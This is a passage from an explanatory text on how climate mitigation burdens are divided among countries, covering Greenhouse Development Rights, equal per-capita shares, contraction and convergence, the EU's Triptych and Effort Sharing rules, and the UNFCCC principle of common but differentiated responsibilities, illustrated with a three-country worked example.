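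It begins with a development threshold, an income below which a person owes nothing for climate policy. Baer and his co-authors put a realistic global poverty line at about $16 a day, or $6,000 a year, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. They add half to allow for a modest but dignified life, which gives $9,000. A country's capability is the total income its people have above this line. Its responsibility is its carbon dioxide emissions since 1990, leaving out those that come from consumption below the line. A single index combines the two:

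index = responsibility^0.4 × capability^0.6

Each country pays in proportion to its index. The authors gave capability the larger weight because they thought charging a poor, high-emitting country was less fair than charging a rich, low-emitting one. They admit that the weights and the threshold are partly arbitrary.

The calculation treats a country as a collection of individuals. Two countries might each have a million people and an average income of $5,000. If everybody in the first earns exactly that, the country has no capability. If 98 per cent of people in the second earn $3,000 and 2 per cent earn $103,000, that country can pay, because it has 20,000 rich people. The rule therefore counts wealthy people in India or China whom the Annex I list exempts, and it exempts poor people in the United States. However, the rule cannot control how a government raises the money, so the cost could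 still fall on the poor.

In the three-country example, if the threshold is half the average income and everyone within a country earns the same, South falls below the threshold and owes nothing. North has to provide about 42 of the 50 units of cuts and Middle about 8, which leaves North, Middle and South with allowances of 8, 22 and 20. Under the same index without a threshold, South would have to provide nearly 6 units, so the exemption matters more to South than the exact weights do.

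On 2005 data, the United States' share of the global bill was 34 per cent, the European Union's 27, China's 7 and India's 0.3. If the bill were 1 per cent of world output, Americans above the threshold would pay an average of $780 a year and Indians above it $51. China's share would be much higher today because its income has grown so much.

The framework measures cuts against a forecast of what a country would emit without any climate policy, a weakness that recalls the Kyoto baselines. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Distribution of Emission Allowances under the Greenhouse Development Rights* (2008) found that the results depend very strongly on these forecasts, and that most Annex I allowances would fall below zero within a few decades.

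Baer and his co-authors defend the plan on practical as well as moral grounds. They argue that rich countries cannot stabilise the climate without poor ones, and that poor ones will not help if this threatens their development. Poor countries might accept the rule for this reason, but the argument does not show why the United States would agree to pay a third of the bill. No climate treaty has used the index.

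### Disputes over counting the past

All these rules need a year to start counting from. Brazil chose 1850 in its 2013 proposal, and Greenhouse Development Rights uses 1990. MATCH found that moving the start from 1890 to 1990 lowered the OECD's share of warming by 6 percentage points and raised Asia's by 8. These changes are modest, but they can have large effects on a budget. If only the latest 400 of the 1,000 past units counted, and the three countries had emitted them in their present proportions, North's debt would shrink from 550 units to 110 and South's budget would fall from 800 to 460.

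The choice of gases can matter more than the date. In the MATCH calculations, counting only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels raised the OECD's share by 21 percentage points and lowered Asia's by 14. Brazil left deforestation, a major source of its own emissions, out of its 1997 figures because, it said, data for each country were not readily available. It included deforestation in its 2013 proposal.

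The usual argument for counting emissions only from 1990 is that it seems wrong to blame people who did not know they were causing harm, such as those who burned coal in 1900. The UN climate panel published its first report in 1990, and no government could claim ignorance after that. But the chemist Svante Arrhenius had described the risk in 1896, and Baer and colleagues note that studies for President Johnson's administration recognised it in the 1960s. That history would support starting around 1970, at least for governments with access to the research.

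A more basic reply is that a fair division need not depend on blame. If some campers drink most of the water before anyone realises the supply is limited, they have done nothing wrong, but the others still have a good claim to what is left. Similarly, the ignorance of early emitters is a strong reason not to punish them, but a much weaker reason to spare them a smaller share of the remaining budget. It is also a reasonable ground for giving them time to adjust, as some defenders of grandfathering propose.

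Others object to inherited guilt, because most of the people who emitted before 1950 are dead and their grandchildren did not choose to build coal-fired power stations. Defenders of historical responsibility reply that states outlive their citizens and routinely repay debts that earlier generations took on. People in rich countries also continue to benefit from the railways, cities and savings that those emissions helped to create.

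The argument from states is weaker where borders have changed. Brazil divided Soviet emissions among the successor states according to what each emitted in 1990, so its proposal gave Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania the same percentage cut as Russia, although Moscow had run the Soviet economy. The argument from benefits is more persuasive, but it supports a different rule. If people owe something because they are richer today, income measures their debt more directly than their ancestors' emissions do. This is a good reason to give capability a large weight and to use past emissions only to distinguish between equally rich countries.

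Trade makes it harder to assign responsibility for recent emissions as well as old ones. Brazil's figures and the Greenhouse Development Rights index both assign emissions to the country where the fuel is burned. If 5 of South's 20 units come from making steel for North, South is responsible for them even though North uses the steel. Counting by consumption would change the totals to 55 for North and 15 for South. But South also gains jobs and profits from the steel, and only its government can regulate the furnaces. If North were responsible for all the emissions in its imports, South would have less reason to clean up its mills. Splitting the 5 units between buyer and seller would take both arguments into account, but governments would then have to agree on the split and on estimates of the carbon in millions of traded goods.

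## Equal rights per head, and contraction and convergence

Governments can argue endlessly about past emissions and ability to pay. A simpler rule needs only a count of each country's people. It treats the atmosphere as something that belongs equally to everyone and divides the remaining emissions accordingly:

allowance = (own population ÷ total population) × cap

With a cap of 50 units, North receives 5, Middle 15 and South 30. North has to cut its emissions by 90% or buy allowances, Middle has to halve its emissions, and South may emit 50% more than it does now. Allocating emission rights per head has been popular with people who design climate treaties. Liu (2020), in *Demographic Change, Carbon Convergence and Climate Policy*, cites a survey of more than forty proposals for a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, about a quarter of which would have used this approach.

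### The claim to an equal share

In *Global Warming in an Unequal World*, the Indian environmentalists Agarwal and Narain (1991) made an early and influential case for equal shares. They were angry about a report by the World Resources Institute, a Washington research group, that had ranked China fourth and India fifth among the countries responsible for global warming.

The dispute was about natural sinks, the oceans, forests and soils that take greenhouse gases out of the air. At the time people emitted about 31 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, and the sinks absorbed more than half of it. The institute assumed the sinks absorbed the same fraction of every country's emissions, which credited the largest emitters with the most absorption. Agarwal and Narain instead divided the absorption among countries by population, and blamed a country only for what it emitted above its share.

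Suppose that the sinks absorb 50 of the 100 units that our three countries emit. The institute's method makes North responsible for 25 of the 50 units that stay in the air, Middle for 15 and South for 10. The Indian method entitles South to 30 units of absorption. South emits only 20, so it is responsible for none of the units that stay in the air and has 10 units of absorption to spare. Agarwal and Narain divided such spare units among the other countries by population, which leaves North responsible for 42.5 units and Middle for 7.5.

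Agarwal and Narain's way of dividing the sinks raised the United States' contribution from 1,000 million to 1,532 million tonnes of carbon equivalent and lowered India's from 230 million to 0.7 million. They thought the institute had exaggerated emissions from deforestation and rice fields in poor countries, but they used its emissions data anyway, so the whole difference came from how they divided the sinks.

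They also proposed a market in which each country would receive a quota in proportion to its population and could sell what it did not use. At $15 a tonne, the United States would have paid $6.3 billion a year for quotas, while China would have received $11.3 billion and India $8.3 billion. (The pamphlet gives the price as $15 per thousand tonnes, but its totals are consistent only with $15 per tonne.) Countries would also pay $25 for each tonne that the sinks could not absorb, which would raise about $90 billion a year for a global climate fund.

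A scientific weakness of the calculation is that the sinks do not absorb a fixed amount of CO2 each year. The oceans absorb so much partly because people have put so much into the air, and they would absorb less if emissions fell. Later versions of the rule avoid this problem by dividing an emissions budget instead. Both versions rest on the same moral claim that nobody has a better right to the atmosphere than anybody else.

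The philosopher Peter Singer made the same claim with a story in *One World* (2002). According to a review in One Country, he imagines a village where everyone puts their waste down a giant sink. Nobody needs a rule until the sink begins to overflow. The villagers then have to limit what each household pours in, and a household that has always poured in the most has no obvious claim to keep doing so. Singer was even willing to ignore past emissions, which he saw as a concession to the rich countries. As a utilitarian, he judged rules by their consequences, and he accepted that someone who could foresee every consequence would probably choose unequal shares. He favoured equal shares because they are simple, so governments might agree on them.

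### Why emissions and not everything else?

Caney (2012), a leading critic of equal shares, wants a far more equal world but denies in *Just Emissions* that it requires equal emissions. In his view, justice concerns the whole package of goods a person has, so someone with a smaller right to emit but better health care or a higher income may have no complaint. Treating the atmosphere as common property does not justify equal emissions either, because the minerals of the deep seabed, the fish of the high seas, satellite orbits and the radio spectrum are arguably common property too, and a person could have less of one and more of another.

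We insist on equality in a few things, such as voting. A rich person may not have two votes, and a poor person may not sell theirs, because equal votes express equal standing as citizens. Caney sees nothing like this in a permit to emit greenhouse gases. People want warmth, light and transport, and they can have these without emissions if someone builds a wind farm or a hydroelectric dam.

People also need different amounts of energy. Someone who lives in a cold place, depends on medical equipment at home or cannot walk far needs more than average. Agarwal and Narain touched on this when they contrasted the "survival emissions" of poor farmers with the "luxury emissions" of rich motorists, but an equal quota per head does not distinguish between the two.

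Defenders of equal shares usually answer that people can trade allowances. Someone who needs more energy can buy extra, and a government that wants to help the sick or the poor can target its help more accurately with money than with emission rights. This deals well with unequal needs, but it makes the original objection harder to meet. If countries can sell their allowances, dividing the emissions budget amounts to dividing a very large sum of money. Under an equal division, Switzerland would receive as much for a banker as Mali would for a farmer. An egalitarian seems to have little reason to divide money that way.

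McLaughlin (2024), in *Global egalitarianism and climate change*, defends equal shares differently. Many people believe that countries that industrialised early have used too much of the atmosphere and owe something for it. To say that anyone has used too much, we need to know how much they were entitled to use. Equal shares provide that figure, whereas a theory that considers only the whole package of goods cannot. McLaughlin points out that Caney himself assumed people have such a share in his earlier work on making polluters pay. The argument shows that we need some measure of fair use, but not that the measure has to be equal. One could instead define overuse as any emissions beyond what a country needed to meet its people's basic needs.

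There is also a practical argument for dealing with emissions separately. Governments disagree so deeply about trade, poverty and development that they might never reach a climate agreement if it had to settle those issues too. Caney replies that leaving those issues out can also cause deadlock. Brazil, South Africa, India and China have all insisted that a fair division must take account of their development needs. The treaty that protects the ozone layer succeeded partly because it combined limits on chemicals with money, technology and the threat of trade restrictions.

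In *Isolationism and the Equal per Capita View*, the philosopher Olle Torpman defends treating emissions separately from problems such as poverty. He argues that the troubling results critics mention either do not follow from this approach or do not count against it. A principle for sharing emissions need not also cure poverty, since other principles can cover that. This seems right in theory, but a negotiator from a poor country has to decide whether to sign the agreement in front of her, and a separate agreement on poverty that nobody has written is not worth much to her.

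The last common objection is that a rule based on population rewards countries for having more people. Probably no government would encourage births to gain emission allowances, because a child costs far more to feed and educate than its allowance would bring in. Still, the objection worried negotiators enough that the rule's supporters looked for a remedy. Singer suggested basing allowances on a forecast of each country's population in some future year, so that a country whose population grew more slowly than expected would gain.

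### How contraction and convergence works

Even people who accept equal shares rarely expect North to cut its emissions by nine-tenths overnight. In the early 1990s the Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London led by the musician Aubrey Meyer, devised a way to reach equality gradually. Under contraction and convergence, governments first agree on a path of falling world emissions, which is the contraction. They then choose a convergence year. Until that year each country's share of the total moves in a straight line from its share of present emissions to its share of population:

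share = emissions share × (years left ÷ length of transition) + population share × (years passed ÷ length of transition)

The country's allowance is this share multiplied by the world total for that year. Bows and Anderson (2008), in *Contraction and convergence*, set out the formula as it appears in the institute's computer model. The formula moves from pure grandfathering to equal shares per head. Halfway through the transition, North's share is 30 per cent, midway between 50 and 10 per cent. With a cap of 50 units, North then receives 15, Middle 15 and South 20.

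The formula leaves governments with one main number to bargain over. To see how much depends on it, suppose that the cap stays at 50 units a year for 40 years, which gives the three countries 2,000 units to divide:

| Year of equality | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 200 | 600 | 1,200 |
| After 20 years | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| After 40 years | 600 | 600 | 800 |

Each year of delay in convergence moves 10 units from South to North. Middle has 30 per cent of the people and 30 per cent of the emissions, so the convergence date doesn't affect its allocation. Two governments could both endorse equal rights in principle and still propose allocations that differ by hundreds of units.

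Delaying convergence is worth even more to North if world emissions shrink each year. Suppose they fall steadily from 100 units to zero over the 40 years, and governments choose the fortieth year for convergence. The total is again 2,000 units, but most of them come in the early years, when shares still resemble present emissions. North gets about 733 units and South 667, although South has six times as many people. Shares per head become equal only when emissions reach zero. This matters for real budgets, which at present rates would run out well before 40 years.

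The shape of the path is also negotiable. *Convergence formula*, a help page for an interactive climate model, describes a curved alternative to the straight line, in which shares change slowly at first and quickly at the end. This spares high emitters an abrupt change in the first year. With the model's default setting and a 40-year transition, North would have about 20 units at the halfway point and South about 15, compared with 15 and 20 on the straight line.

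A treaty to equalise emissions per head would matter less if they were converging without one. Liu examined 119 countries from 1960 to 2014 and found that emissions per head tended to grow faster where they had started low. The gaps narrowed among rich countries but did not clearly narrow across the world as a whole.

### The population cut-off year

To address the worry about population growth, the Global Commons Institute proposed a cut-off year, after which a country's allowance would no longer rise with its population. Users of its model could choose any cut-off year from 2000 to 2050 that was no later than the convergence year.

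An early cut-off works against countries with young, growing populations, most of which are poor, and favours countries whose populations are shrinking. Say the three countries have 10, 30 and 60 million people when governments freeze the figures, and South then grows to 90 million by the convergence year while the others stay the same. South still receives 30 units, but for more people. The average person in North ends up with one and a half times as much as the average person in South, in the year when their shares were supposed to become equal. With up-to-date figures, South would have received almost 35 units. *Pathway Allocation Functions*, the documentation for a current software package that calculates fair shares, describes a version that takes population from the first year of the transition, the earliest possible cut-off.

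Governments would also have to decide whom to count. The institute's slogan was that every adult has an equal right to emit, but its model counted children too. According to Liu, the share of people under 15 in the 2010s ranged from about 15 to 45 per cent across regions. If children made up 15 per cent of North's population, 30 per cent of Middle's and 45 per cent of South's, counting only adults would reduce South's allowance from 30 units to about 26.

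### Bows and Anderson's test of the model

The institute's model, CCOptions, was a spreadsheet for policymakers. The user picked a target for the amount of CO2 in the air, a convergence year and several other values, and the spreadsheet calculated an emissions path for every country. CCOptions drew on a scientific model from Britain's Hadley Centre, and Bows and Anderson, two climate researchers at the University of Manchester, compared the two models' results.

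For a target of 450 parts per million of CO2, the CCOptions spreadsheet gave the right total for allowable emissions. For 550 parts per million, it gave 700 to 730 billion tonnes of carbon between 1990 and 2100, compared with about 800 billion in the scientific model, so its cuts were larger than the target required. This was because CCOptions fitted statistical curves to the output of other models instead of representing the physics of the climate, and the curves fitted less well at higher concentrations. It also assumed that the climate was less sensitive to CO2 than the Hadley Centre's model did.

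Users of the model had to enter both total emissions for the century and the level for a later year. If the two did not match, the model would produce a nonsensical path in which world emissions fell and then rose again. The model left out fuel for international shipping and aviation, and it included emissions from deforestation in the world total without assigning them to any country.

Bows and Anderson praised the aim and the spreadsheet's openness, since anyone could inspect its workings and read off a result for a single country. But they judged it "potentially misleading to all but the well-informed user", and advised the institute to take the world budget from proper climate models and only divide it. Nearly all their criticism concerns the contraction. The rule for dividing emissions held up because it is ordinary arithmetic, with no scientific content to get wrong.

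### Who supported it, and how it was meant to win over the Senate

The campaign for contraction and convergence was run by a handful of people but won wide support. Bows and Anderson list endorsements from Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, the European Parliament, the African group of states and the German government's advisory council on global change. In 2000 the Royal Commission used the rule to calculate a fair British contribution, with convergence in 2050, and arrived at a 60 per cent cut in CO2 by that year. The British government adopted this figure as its goal in 2003. A country can thus use the rule to set its own target without waiting for others to agree.

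The institute also hoped to satisfy the United States Senate, which had demanded in 1997 that developing countries accept commitments in the same period as rich ones. In *C&C and the Byrd Hagel Resolution*, a briefing for the institute, Evans notes that the Senate spoke of commitments to "limit or reduce" emissions. Rich countries could therefore reduce theirs while developing countries limited the growth of theirs on the same timetable. He concludes that the Senate's words could only mean contraction and convergence.

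This claim is too strong. Any treaty that gave developing countries scheduled limits would have met the condition, whether or not the limits led to equality. Evans also left out the Senate's other condition, about harm to the American economy. Under the formula, the United States would have had to make deep cuts or buy allowances from other countries, year after year. The American legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach argued in 2010 that equal shares would move hundreds of billions of dollars from rich countries to poor ones, and that insisting on them would doom any agreement.

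### Copenhagen and the leaked Danish text

Some of the rule's opponents were not rich. During the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, the Guardian published a draft agreement that the Danish hosts had prepared with a small group of governments. Under the draft, world emissions would halve by 2050, compared with 1990, and rich countries would cut theirs by 80 per cent. According to an analysis by developing countries, which the Guardian also reported, this would let rich countries emit 2.67 tonnes per person in 2050 and poor countries no more than 1.44.

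The draft did not apply contraction and convergence, since people in rich countries would still have emitted nearly twice as much as people in poor ones after 40 years. But it did show how promises that do not mention poor countries can still limit their emissions. If our three countries agree to cut their total emissions from 100 units to 50, and North promises to cut its own from 50 to 10, then Middle and South have 40 units left. Together they now emit 50, so they have implicitly accepted a cut of a fifth. Each person in North would still emit more than twice as much as each person in the other two.

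Many delegates from developing countries were furious about both the numbers and the private drafting. The writer Mark Lynas, who attended the final talks with the Maldives' delegation, reported that China insisted on deleting even the rich countries' promise to cut their own emissions by 80 per cent. Combined with the goal of halving world emissions, that promise would have implied a limit on developing countries' emissions. The final accord contained neither target.

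Poor countries had good reasons to dislike contraction and convergence itself. It starts from present emissions, so the countries that have polluted most keep the largest allowances for decades, and it ignores their past emissions. India wanted equal rights without a long wait, and Indian researchers often preferred an equal division of all emissions, past and future. *Pathway Allocation Functions* states that the starting point has no ethical basis and that the rule ignores historical responsibility and ability to pay.

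China's interests had also changed. In Agarwal and Narain's calculation, China would earn the most from equal shares. By 2009 the average person in China emitted more than the world average, so China would have had to buy allowances. Today it produces 32 per cent of the world's fossil CO2 and has about 17 per cent of its people. Moving immediately to equal shares per head would cut China's share by almost half and the United States' by about two-thirds, so the two largest emitters would both lose from a rule that people often describe as a transfer from the rich to the poor. India's share would more than double. The European Union would lose very little, because it has about 5 per cent of the world's people and 6 per cent of its emissions.

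### Letting poor countries start later

In 2006 Niklas Höhne, Michel den Elzen and Martin Weiss proposed a variant called common but differentiated convergence. Rich countries would start cutting their emissions per head at once and reach a low level over, say, 40 years. A developing country would have no binding limit until its emissions per head reached a certain percentage of the world average. It would then also have 40 years to reach that low level. Because the world average falls as rich countries cut, a developing country might have to start cutting even if its own emissions had stopped growing.

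In the three-country example, if the total population is 100 million, average emissions are 1 unit per million people. North emits 5 units per million, Middle 1 and South a third of a unit. If the threshold is the world average, North and Middle start immediately and South waits.

This variant answers two complaints about the original formula. Countries that industrialised late get more time, as rich countries did, and the poorest countries no longer receive allowances far above their needs, which critics had compared with the surplus Russia gained at Kyoto. However, selling those spare allowances was the poorest countries' main source of income under contraction and convergence, so the variant frees them from limits but removes that income.

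The other countries also have to emit less to make up for those that wait. Halfway through the original transition, South receives 20 of the 50 units. If South has no limit and its emissions have grown to 25 by then, North and Middle have to share 25 units instead of 30, or the world exceeds its cap. The variant also brings back the staggered timetable that the Senate had opposed.

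## The European Union: a group of states that did adopt a formula

No worldwide climate treaty has adopted any of these formulas, but European Union members have used two others to divide emission cuts among themselves. The first guided bargaining in 1997 over the Union's joint Kyoto target. The second, based mainly on income per head, has produced legally binding national targets since 2013.

### The Triptych method

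In 1996 the EU's fifteen members wanted a common position for Kyoto but disagreed about the size of the joint cut and about whether every country should cut equally. The Netherlands, which would chair the Union's meetings in the first half of 1997, hired researchers at Utrecht University to help. Phylipsen and Blok (2013), in *European experiences with burden sharing in climate change*, describe the method they designed there. They started from three arguments that governments kept making for a lenient target: a lot of heavy industry, a dependence on coal, or a low standard of living that was supposed to rise. Their method, named after a painting in three panels, has a separate rule for each:

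- For electricity, they took each country's expected demand, reduced it for better efficiency, and set minimum shares for renewable energy and maximum shares for coal and oil. They left nuclear power to each government.
- For heavy industry, they assumed the same yearly improvement in energy efficiency everywhere and applied it to each country's expected output.
- For everything else, including homes, transport, farming and light industry, emissions per head would become equal in 2030. By 2010 each country would be halfway there.

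The three results add up to a national allowance, and a government could make its cuts in any sector. The last rule applies contraction and convergence to part of the economy.

In a simplified version for the three-country example, half of each country's emissions come from power stations and heavy industry, and every country halves these. North keeps 12.5 units, Middle 7.5 and South 5. Each country's share of the other 25 units is halfway between its share of present emissions and its share of population, which gives North 7.5, Middle 7.5 and South 10. The totals are 20, 15 and 15, compared with 25, 15 and 10 under grandfathering.

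In 1990, emissions in the third category were about 1.5 tonnes of CO2 per person in Portugal, 4.2 in the EU as a whole and 13 in Luxembourg, where many foreign drivers fill their tanks. Convergence therefore let Portugal's emissions in this category grow by 28 per cent and required Luxembourg to cut its own by 39 per cent. Nearly half of Germany's cut came from electricity, because of the limit on coal. Sweden received the largest increase. It planned to close its nuclear reactors, and the method allowed for this by letting emissions from its power stations rise from 4 to 20 million tonnes.

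### From the first numbers to the final targets

The process also included workshops for the negotiators. In Dublin in September 1996, they placed anonymous stickers on charts to show what they thought the EU should offer. To their surprise, they mostly agreed on a cut of around 15 per cent, with different targets for different countries. At a second workshop, in the Dutch town of Zeist in January 1997, they saw the researchers' Triptych results and asked for variations. The researchers then tested the effect of heated truck cabins in the Nordic countries and of printing large amounts of banknote paper. Nearly every government had believed that its circumstances entitled it to more emissions, but the tests showed that most of these circumstances made little difference.

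The Dutch then negotiated with each member separately, and ministers reached an agreement in March 1997. After Kyoto reduced the joint target from the 15 per cent that the EU had offered to 8, they renegotiated the shares in June 1998 with Britain in the chair. The table shows the change in emissions from 1990 to about 2010 at each stage:

| Country | Triptych, main case | March 1997 | June 1998 |
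|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | −20.8% | −30% | −28% |
| Germany | −21.7% | −25% | −21% |
| United Kingdom | −19.9% | −10% | −12.5% |
| France | −12.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Greece | −3.0% | +30% | +25% |
| Sweden | +21.0% | +5% | +4% |
| Portugal | +19.4% | +40% | +27% |
| EU total | −12.9% | about −10% | −8% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the Triptych figures cover only CO2 and the final targets cover six gases. Germany's final target is almost identical to its Triptych figure, but the EU's overall target had eased by about five points, so Germany took on a larger share of the effort, as did Luxembourg. Portugal ended up about as far above the EU average as Triptych had put it. The largest departures from Triptych were Greece, which was allowed 28 points more, and Sweden, which was allowed 17 points less.

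Across all fifteen members, the final targets differ from the Triptych results by an average of about nine percentage points. The correlation is still about 0.75, so countries with lenient Triptych results usually got lenient targets. Jansen, Battjes and colleagues (2001) observe in *Sharing the burden of greenhouse gas mitigation* that Kyoto's own targets did not follow any specific method.

### Effort Sharing: targets based on income

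By 2008 the EU had 27 members and a carbon market, the Emissions Trading System, which covered power stations and heavy industry. From 2013 these plants came under a single European cap with no national shares, so governments only had to divide the money from selling the allowances. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed grandfathering 90 per cent of the allowances for auction, distributing them according to each country's emissions in 2005, and shifting the rest towards poorer members.

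The remaining emissions, mostly from transport, buildings, farming and waste, needed national targets. The Commission compared four rules for setting them. Equal percentage cuts, or cuts wherever they were cheapest, would have cost poor members a disproportionate share of their income. Equal emissions per head would have given some countries targets they could not reach. The Commission chose the fourth rule, which set targets by income per head, and estimated that it would cost the Union as a whole hardly more than the cheapest option.

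For 2020 the limits were an increase of 20 per cent for the poorest member and a cut of 20 per cent for the richest, compared with 2005. A country with average income had to cut by 12 per cent. For a country below the average, the rule was:

target = 20 − 32 × (own income − lowest income) ÷ (average income − lowest income)

In 2005, income per head was about €2,800 in Bulgaria (the poorest member), €6,400 in Poland and €22,500 in the EU as a whole. Poland was therefore 18 per cent of the way from Bulgaria's level to the EU average. Subtracting 18 per cent of 32 from 20 gives about 14, which matches Poland's legal target of a 14 per cent increase in emissions. Luxembourg was far richer than Ireland, but both had to cut emissions by 20 per cent, the maximum required of any member.

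A 2018 law set targets for 2030 that ranged from no change for the poorest member to a cut of 40 per cent for the richest. In 2023 the EU tightened the targets to a cut of 10 per cent for the poorest and 50 per cent for the richest. Bulgaria now has to cut by 10 per cent, Poland by 17.7, Portugal by 28.7, and Germany and Luxembourg by 50.

The same kind of rule can produce the 50 units of cuts in the three-country example. If South may keep its present emissions and North must cut by 80 per cent, Middle, whose income is just below the average, must cut by a third. North then has 10 units, Middle 20 and South 20.

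Member states can sell allowances they do not need. Sophie Schwab and Jana Viktoria Nysten, in a legal study presented by Scriba (2026) in *Neuer Würzburger Bericht*, describe the national targets as an expression of fairness and solidarity and the transfers as a way to keep costs down. If a country exceeds its limit and does not buy enough allowances, the Commission deducts the shortfall, plus 8 per cent, from its allowance for the next year. Germany bought allowances from Bulgaria, Czechia and Hungary to cover its excess up to 2020 and will probably need more. According to Table.Media's *Effort sharing* (2026), the German government's expert council expects the country to miss its present targets by even more than it had previously thought.

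Emissions in these sectors barely changed in 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU greenhouse gas emissions fell in 2025, but nine countries lagged behind* (2026) reports that the Commission expects a fall of 38.5 per cent by 2030, short of the 40 per cent target.

### The rules after 2030

The national targets end in 2030, and the EU has not decided what will replace them. In March 2026, it committed itself to a new overall target of cutting net emissions to 90 per cent below 1990 levels by 2040, according to the German Environment Agency's *How the EU Can Strengthen Its Post-2030 Climate Agenda*. Up to 5 percentage points of this may come from credits for cuts in countries outside the EU. The Commission consulted the public on national targets from February to May and planned to propose a law in December. *The EU has postponed the update to its environmental legislation until 2027* (Semenova, 2026),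 citing Politico, reports that the Commission has postponed the proposal until at least the first quarter of 2027.

Graichen, Gores and Cludius (2026), in *National targets and the ETS in a post-2030 climate target architecture*, expect national targets to continue, since the compromise text for the 2040 law calls for solidarity and fairness between members. They think the income rule would still work, because the gap between the richest and poorest members will remain large. It may be harder to decide which emissions the targets should cover. From 2028 a second carbon market will cap emissions from road transport and buildings at the European level. If the national targets covered only what the carbon markets leave out, they would gradually become targets for farming, which is politically sensitive and very unevenly spread across Europe. Graichen and colleagues doubt that governments could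 agree on a rule for dividing such targets.

### Why agreement was possible

One explanation is that EU members share a legal order and a court. This made the Effort Sharing targets credible, because a government that accepts a strict limit can expect its neighbours to keep to theirs. The shared legal order explains less about the political agreement ministers reached in 1997, which became binding EU law only in 2002.

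Majority voting also seems to have mattered less than one might expect. EU environmental law usually needs only a qualified majority, whereas a single government can block an agreement in the UN talks. But in 1997 the Dutch sought every member's consent, and in December 2008 all 27 members supported the final compromise. *Differentiation, leaders and fairness* (Ringius, 1997) concludes that members' ability to block economically harmful agreements was not an essential issue in European climate policy before Kyoto. The possibility of a vote may still have encouraged reluctant governments to settle.

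The small number and similarity of the EU's members cannot be the main reason either. Between the two agreements, the EU grew from 15 to 27 members and became much less equal. In 2005, income per head in Luxembourg was more than 20 times that in Bulgaria, not far short of the 30-fold gap between North and South in our example. Yet governments followed a formula more closely in 2008 than in 1997. Still, 27 is far fewer than the 198 parties to the climate convention, and Luxembourg has fewer people than many European cities.

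Payments in other areas probably helped more. Since 1994 the EU's Cohesion Fund had paid for transport and environmental projects in members whose income per head was below 90 per cent of the average. Helping poorer members catch up was already official policy, so Portugal and Greece did not have to argue for it again when they asked for limits that left room for growth. In 2008 eastern European governments feared for their economies, and the others won them over by allowing more use of foreign credits and giving some industries and coal-dependent power companies free allowances.

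In both rounds governments also agreed on at least an approximate total before they divided it. In Dublin they settled on about 15 per cent, and in March 2007 their leaders promised a 20 per cent cut by 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed national targets. With a total set, a government that asks for a smaller cut has to say who should make a larger one. However, the shares that ministers agreed in March 1997 added up to only 10 per cent, and they left the other 5 points for later. A total also does not make governments willing to divide it, as China's resistance at Copenhagen showed.

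Canada is a useful test of these explanations because it has only ten provinces, a supreme court and a long-standing system of payments to poorer provinces, and after Kyoto it had a national total to divide. The federal government commissioned a study of how the Triptych method would divide that total. According to Phylipsen and Blok, economically powerful, high-emitting provinces resisted so strongly that talks on a division went no further. Shared institutions, payments, a small number of parties and a fixed total were therefore not enough to produce an agreement.

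In Europe, the largest members happened to have cheap ways to cut emissions. Germany was closing old factories in the east, and Britain was replacing coal with gas in its power stations. Based on 1990 CO2 figures, the final Kyoto targets required these two countries to cut about 277 million tonnes, while the other thirteen members together could emit about as much as before. Because much of the cut was happening anyway, it was much easier to give countries such as Portugal generous targets. In Canada, by contrast, the provinces that stood to lose the most could refuse.

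### Did the formula only dress up a political bargain?

This objection is largely right for the final Kyoto targets. The British did not use updated Triptych results in 1998, and the new shares depended more on which countries seemed to have contributed least in the earlier round. In 1997, France, Greece and Portugal had hardly improved on their original offers, regardless of their Triptych results.

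The calculations may still have changed what other governments were willing to accept. Before the workshops, members' offers added up to a cut of only 3 per cent, but by March 1997 they had agreed to about 10 per cent. Most of those that had offered less than their Triptych result raised their offers by around 10 percentage points, and Ireland raised its offer by 20. Phylipsen and Blok attribute the change to the better understanding that the method and the workshops produced, but they designed the method, so they are not neutral. Governments would also have been under pressure as Kyoto approached, with or without the calculations. The March offer also depended on other rich countries making similar cuts, which made an ambitious offer less risky.

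The 2008 targets are harder to dismiss, because governments adopted the Commission's national figures without renegotiating them, even during a financial crisis. Politics affected the inputs instead. The Commission measured cuts from 2005, partly because it had no separate data for these sectors before then. This favoured countries such as Spain, Austria and Italy, whose emissions had risen since 1990 and who might otherwise have opposed the plan. The targets for six of the older members allowed more emissions from these sectors than in 1990.

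For 2030, the Commission also adjusted richer members' targets according to how cheaply they could cut emissions. Under the 2018 law, Ireland would have had to cut by 39 per cent based on income alone, but the adjustment reduced this to 30 per cent. A government could still bargain, but it needed an argument that fitted a general rule, and if it won a smaller cut, either other members had to cut more or the total reduction would be smaller.

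## Common but differentiated responsibilities: from fixed country lists to self-set pledges

EU governments bargained over the inputs to a formula, but the 198 parties to the climate convention have only the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) and still disagree about what it requires of each of them.

### The wording of Article 3.1

According to the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, countries should protect the climate "on the basis of equity" and in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should therefore take the lead.

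The word "responsibility" can mean blame for harm or a job that someone has to do. Developing countries have usually read it in the first sense, as a debt for past emissions. The UNFCCC preamble gives this reading some support, since it notes that developed countries produced the largest share of past and current emissions. The United States has preferred the second sense. At the Rio summit, it put on record that it would lead because of its wealth and technical skill, and that it accepted no liability. Article 3.1 gives no starting year for counting emissions and no list of gases.

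"Capability" is just as open to interpretation. China has the world's second-largest economy, but its income per person is only about the world average. Unlike the Greenhouse Development Rights index, the article also gives no weights for combining responsibility with capability.

In the three-country example, Middle must make 10 of the 50 units of cuts if shares are based on past emissions, but 14 if they are based on income. The instruction that rich countries should take the lead hardly narrows the choice. North would be in the lead if it cut its emissions by 52 per cent, or 26 units, while the others cut theirs by 48 per cent. It would also be in the lead if it made all 50 units of cuts and stopped emitting.

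### Annex I and the countries outside it

The negotiators of 1992 avoided these questions by listing countries by name. Annex I consisted of OECD members and the former communist countries of Europe. Annex II, a shorter list without the former communist countries, named the countries that had to help pay for action in the developing world. Even these countries accepted little. The United Nations University records that returning to 1990 emission levels by 2000 was a voluntary goal, which the United States had opposed.

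Annex I was a fairly good guide to wealth and emissions at the time. Lemmet (2026), in *After Belém, rebuilding Rio*, compares the two groups then and now:

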